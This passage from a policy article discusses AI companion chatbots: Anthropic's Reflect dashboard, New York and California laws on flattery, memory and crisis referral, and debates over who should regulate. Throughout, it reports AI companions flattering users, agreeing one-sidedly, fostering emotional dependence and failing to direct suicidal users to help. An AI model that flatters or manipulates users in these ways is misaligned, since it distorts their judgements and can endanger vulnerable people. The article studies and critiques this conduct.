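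Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, described the aim differently in Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*, saying the company wanted people to meet their goals more efficiently and "hopefully get off of Claude". At launch, the dashboard didn't show how long people had spent using Claude. Linthicum said Anthropic hadn't been tracking this because the product team "didn't want to maximize" it. That is a good reason not to make time spent a target, but people who worry they use Claude too much would want to see the figure. Anthropic plans to add it.

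Anthropic's announcement doesn't report any test of whether Reflect changes people's behaviour. The company's survey of Claude users can't show whether it does, because Reflect launched between the survey's two rounds and many respondents may never have opened it. A better test would switch break reminders on for a random half of willing users and compare how long the two groups used Claude and how well they slept.

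The timing of a reminder also matters. California's first companion law required one every three hours for users known to be minors. But when Muldoon and Mullally asked people aged 18 to 24 in the UK how long they spent with a companion each day, only about 1% chose two hours, the longest answer shown. If younger teenagers are similar, hardly any would see the reminder. Those who did would be the heaviest users, who may find it hardest to stop.

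### What US laws require

Most US rules on AI companions come from the states, some of which acted after the deaths of young users such as Sewell Setzer. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help. Ten add protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content, and several forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals.

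Telling people that a companion is an AI stops them from mistaking it for a person, but it probably does little to protect them from sycophancy. ELIZA's users knew it was a program and still grew attached to it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, labelling replies as AI-written made no significant difference to people's judgements.

A crisis procedure addresses the more specific failure that Setzer's mother described, in which the AI did not direct a suicidal user to human help. A referral can still be clumsy, as it was for Brooke Lim, the terminally ill Replika user. Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise when deciding how the AI should respond to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

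New York and California passed stricter laws in autumn 2026. The table compares these with the two states' earlier laws.

| Law | In force | Main protection | Rule on flattery | Rule on memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Now | Reminders that the companion is an AI, and crisis referral, for all users | None | None |
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Since January 2026 | AI notices and a crisis procedure for all users, with extra duties towards known minors | None | None |
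| California, Adam's Law (2026) | Mostly from July 2027 | Design rules and parental controls for under-18s | Reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery | Off by default, with some exceptions at 16 and 17 |
| New York, S. 9051-B (2026) | From January 2027 | Ban on twelve kinds of unsafe feature for under-18s | Ban on flattery and sycophancy | Ban on using personal matters from earlier sessions or from more than 12 hours ago |

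Adam's Law also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that the law probably covers some general assistants as well as companion apps, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do. Companies must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone, so some adults could get a less flattering companion too.

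The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), has two weaknesses. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, apparently from January 2027, but most of its own duties start that July, so neither set seems to apply for six months. It also exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from its independent safety audits until 2032. The exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, including Character.AI, judging by the winning bid for its platform.

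### Can a law prevent flattery?

The ban in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) is the most direct attempt to prevent excessive agreement, but the text doesn't define "flattery or sycophancy". In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says such broad terms leave it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. California's wording covers only praise that is disproportionate to the context, which allows deserved praise but still requires someone to judge how much praise a child deserved.

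Neither law clearly covers perspective sycophancy. A companion could avoid flattering a 15-year-old and still list only the ways her sister had treated her badly. Rathje and colleagues' results suggest that this one-sided list alone could harden her view.

Some parts of New York's law could prevent useful replies. It prohibits outputs framed as the companion's personal opinion, which might stop a companion from saying "I think you were unfair to your sister". It also prohibits unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response, although asking how someone feels may be a good alternative to agreeing at once. A court might read these rules more narrowly, but a cautious company may still avoid such replies.

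The memory rules involve a similar trade-off. If a girl complains about her sister on Monday, New York's rule would stop the companion from using the complaint on Tuesday, so it couldn't keep treating the complaint as a fact about her family. But if she had also talked on Monday about hurting herself, the companion couldn't use that either. California's law makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's memory rule does not.

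### Federal and foreign rules

Congress could replace much of this. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four bills on children's online safety in August 2026, including protections against harm from chatbots. The House had already passed a rival package, which several senators called "toothless". Stan's (2026) *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* reports that another Senate draft would override state AI laws. In late October, Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

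Federal and state agencies can also act under existing law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing influence on adults' values. It bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. However, a regulator would have to show that a companion's flattery had impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, which would be difficult if the user was happy with the result. In December 2025, China's internet regulator also proposed rules covering adults, which would have required human-like AI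 services to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

### Who should be responsible?

Muldoon and Mullally want governments to ban manipulative design that makes money from emotional dependence, including sycophantic personalities and "relationship upgrades" reserved for paying users. They suggest that a panel of safeguarding and design experts could judge which features qualify. A panel could identify paid upgrades fairly easily but would have more trouble with personalities, because the same warm reply might comfort a grieving man and encourage a lonely one to stay online all night.

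Kuyda takes a different view in her interview with Rödder, published in February 2026. She says founders, not users, are responsible for making companions safe, but that the industry should develop standards with researchers instead of having lawmakers impose them. "What can regulation really do? It can ban things," she said. The problems with New York's wording support her argument to some extent, and developers can change a model much faster than legislators can amend a law.

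Kuyda's own example from Italy supports her case less well. Italian authorities fined Replika about $5 million in 2025 for breaking European data protection law. Kuyda said the dispute was mainly about simple things, such as whether Replika had an age gate. But the app launched in 2017 and had no age gate until 2023. Rödder pointed out that new users only have to state their age. Kuyda replied that demanding identity documents would force the company to store extremely sensitive data. California's proposed age-check rules reject self-declaration but allow methods that confirm someone is an adult without revealing anything else about them.

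Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also opposes age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, which would leave children access to useful tools. But parental controls only work if parents know about the companion and have time to manage the controls, and a lonely teenager may be using a companion because nobody at home is paying attention.

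Kuyda says most Replika users are over 30, so laws for children would do little for them. Adults might reasonably object to any law that stopped them choosing an agreeable companion. People are free to read comforting novels and phone the friend who always takes their side. Someone who has just come home from their father's funeral may want comfort more than an accurate account of how they treated him.

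This objection is strongest when people know what they are choosing, which participants in the political experiments did not. Telling adults that a companion tends to agree with its users might therefore protect them better than telling them that it is an AI, while leaving them free to use it. In Chandra and colleagues' model, knowing about possible flattery protected many of the simulated users, though not all. A company could test this on real people by showing a random half of its users how often their companion had taken their side that month.
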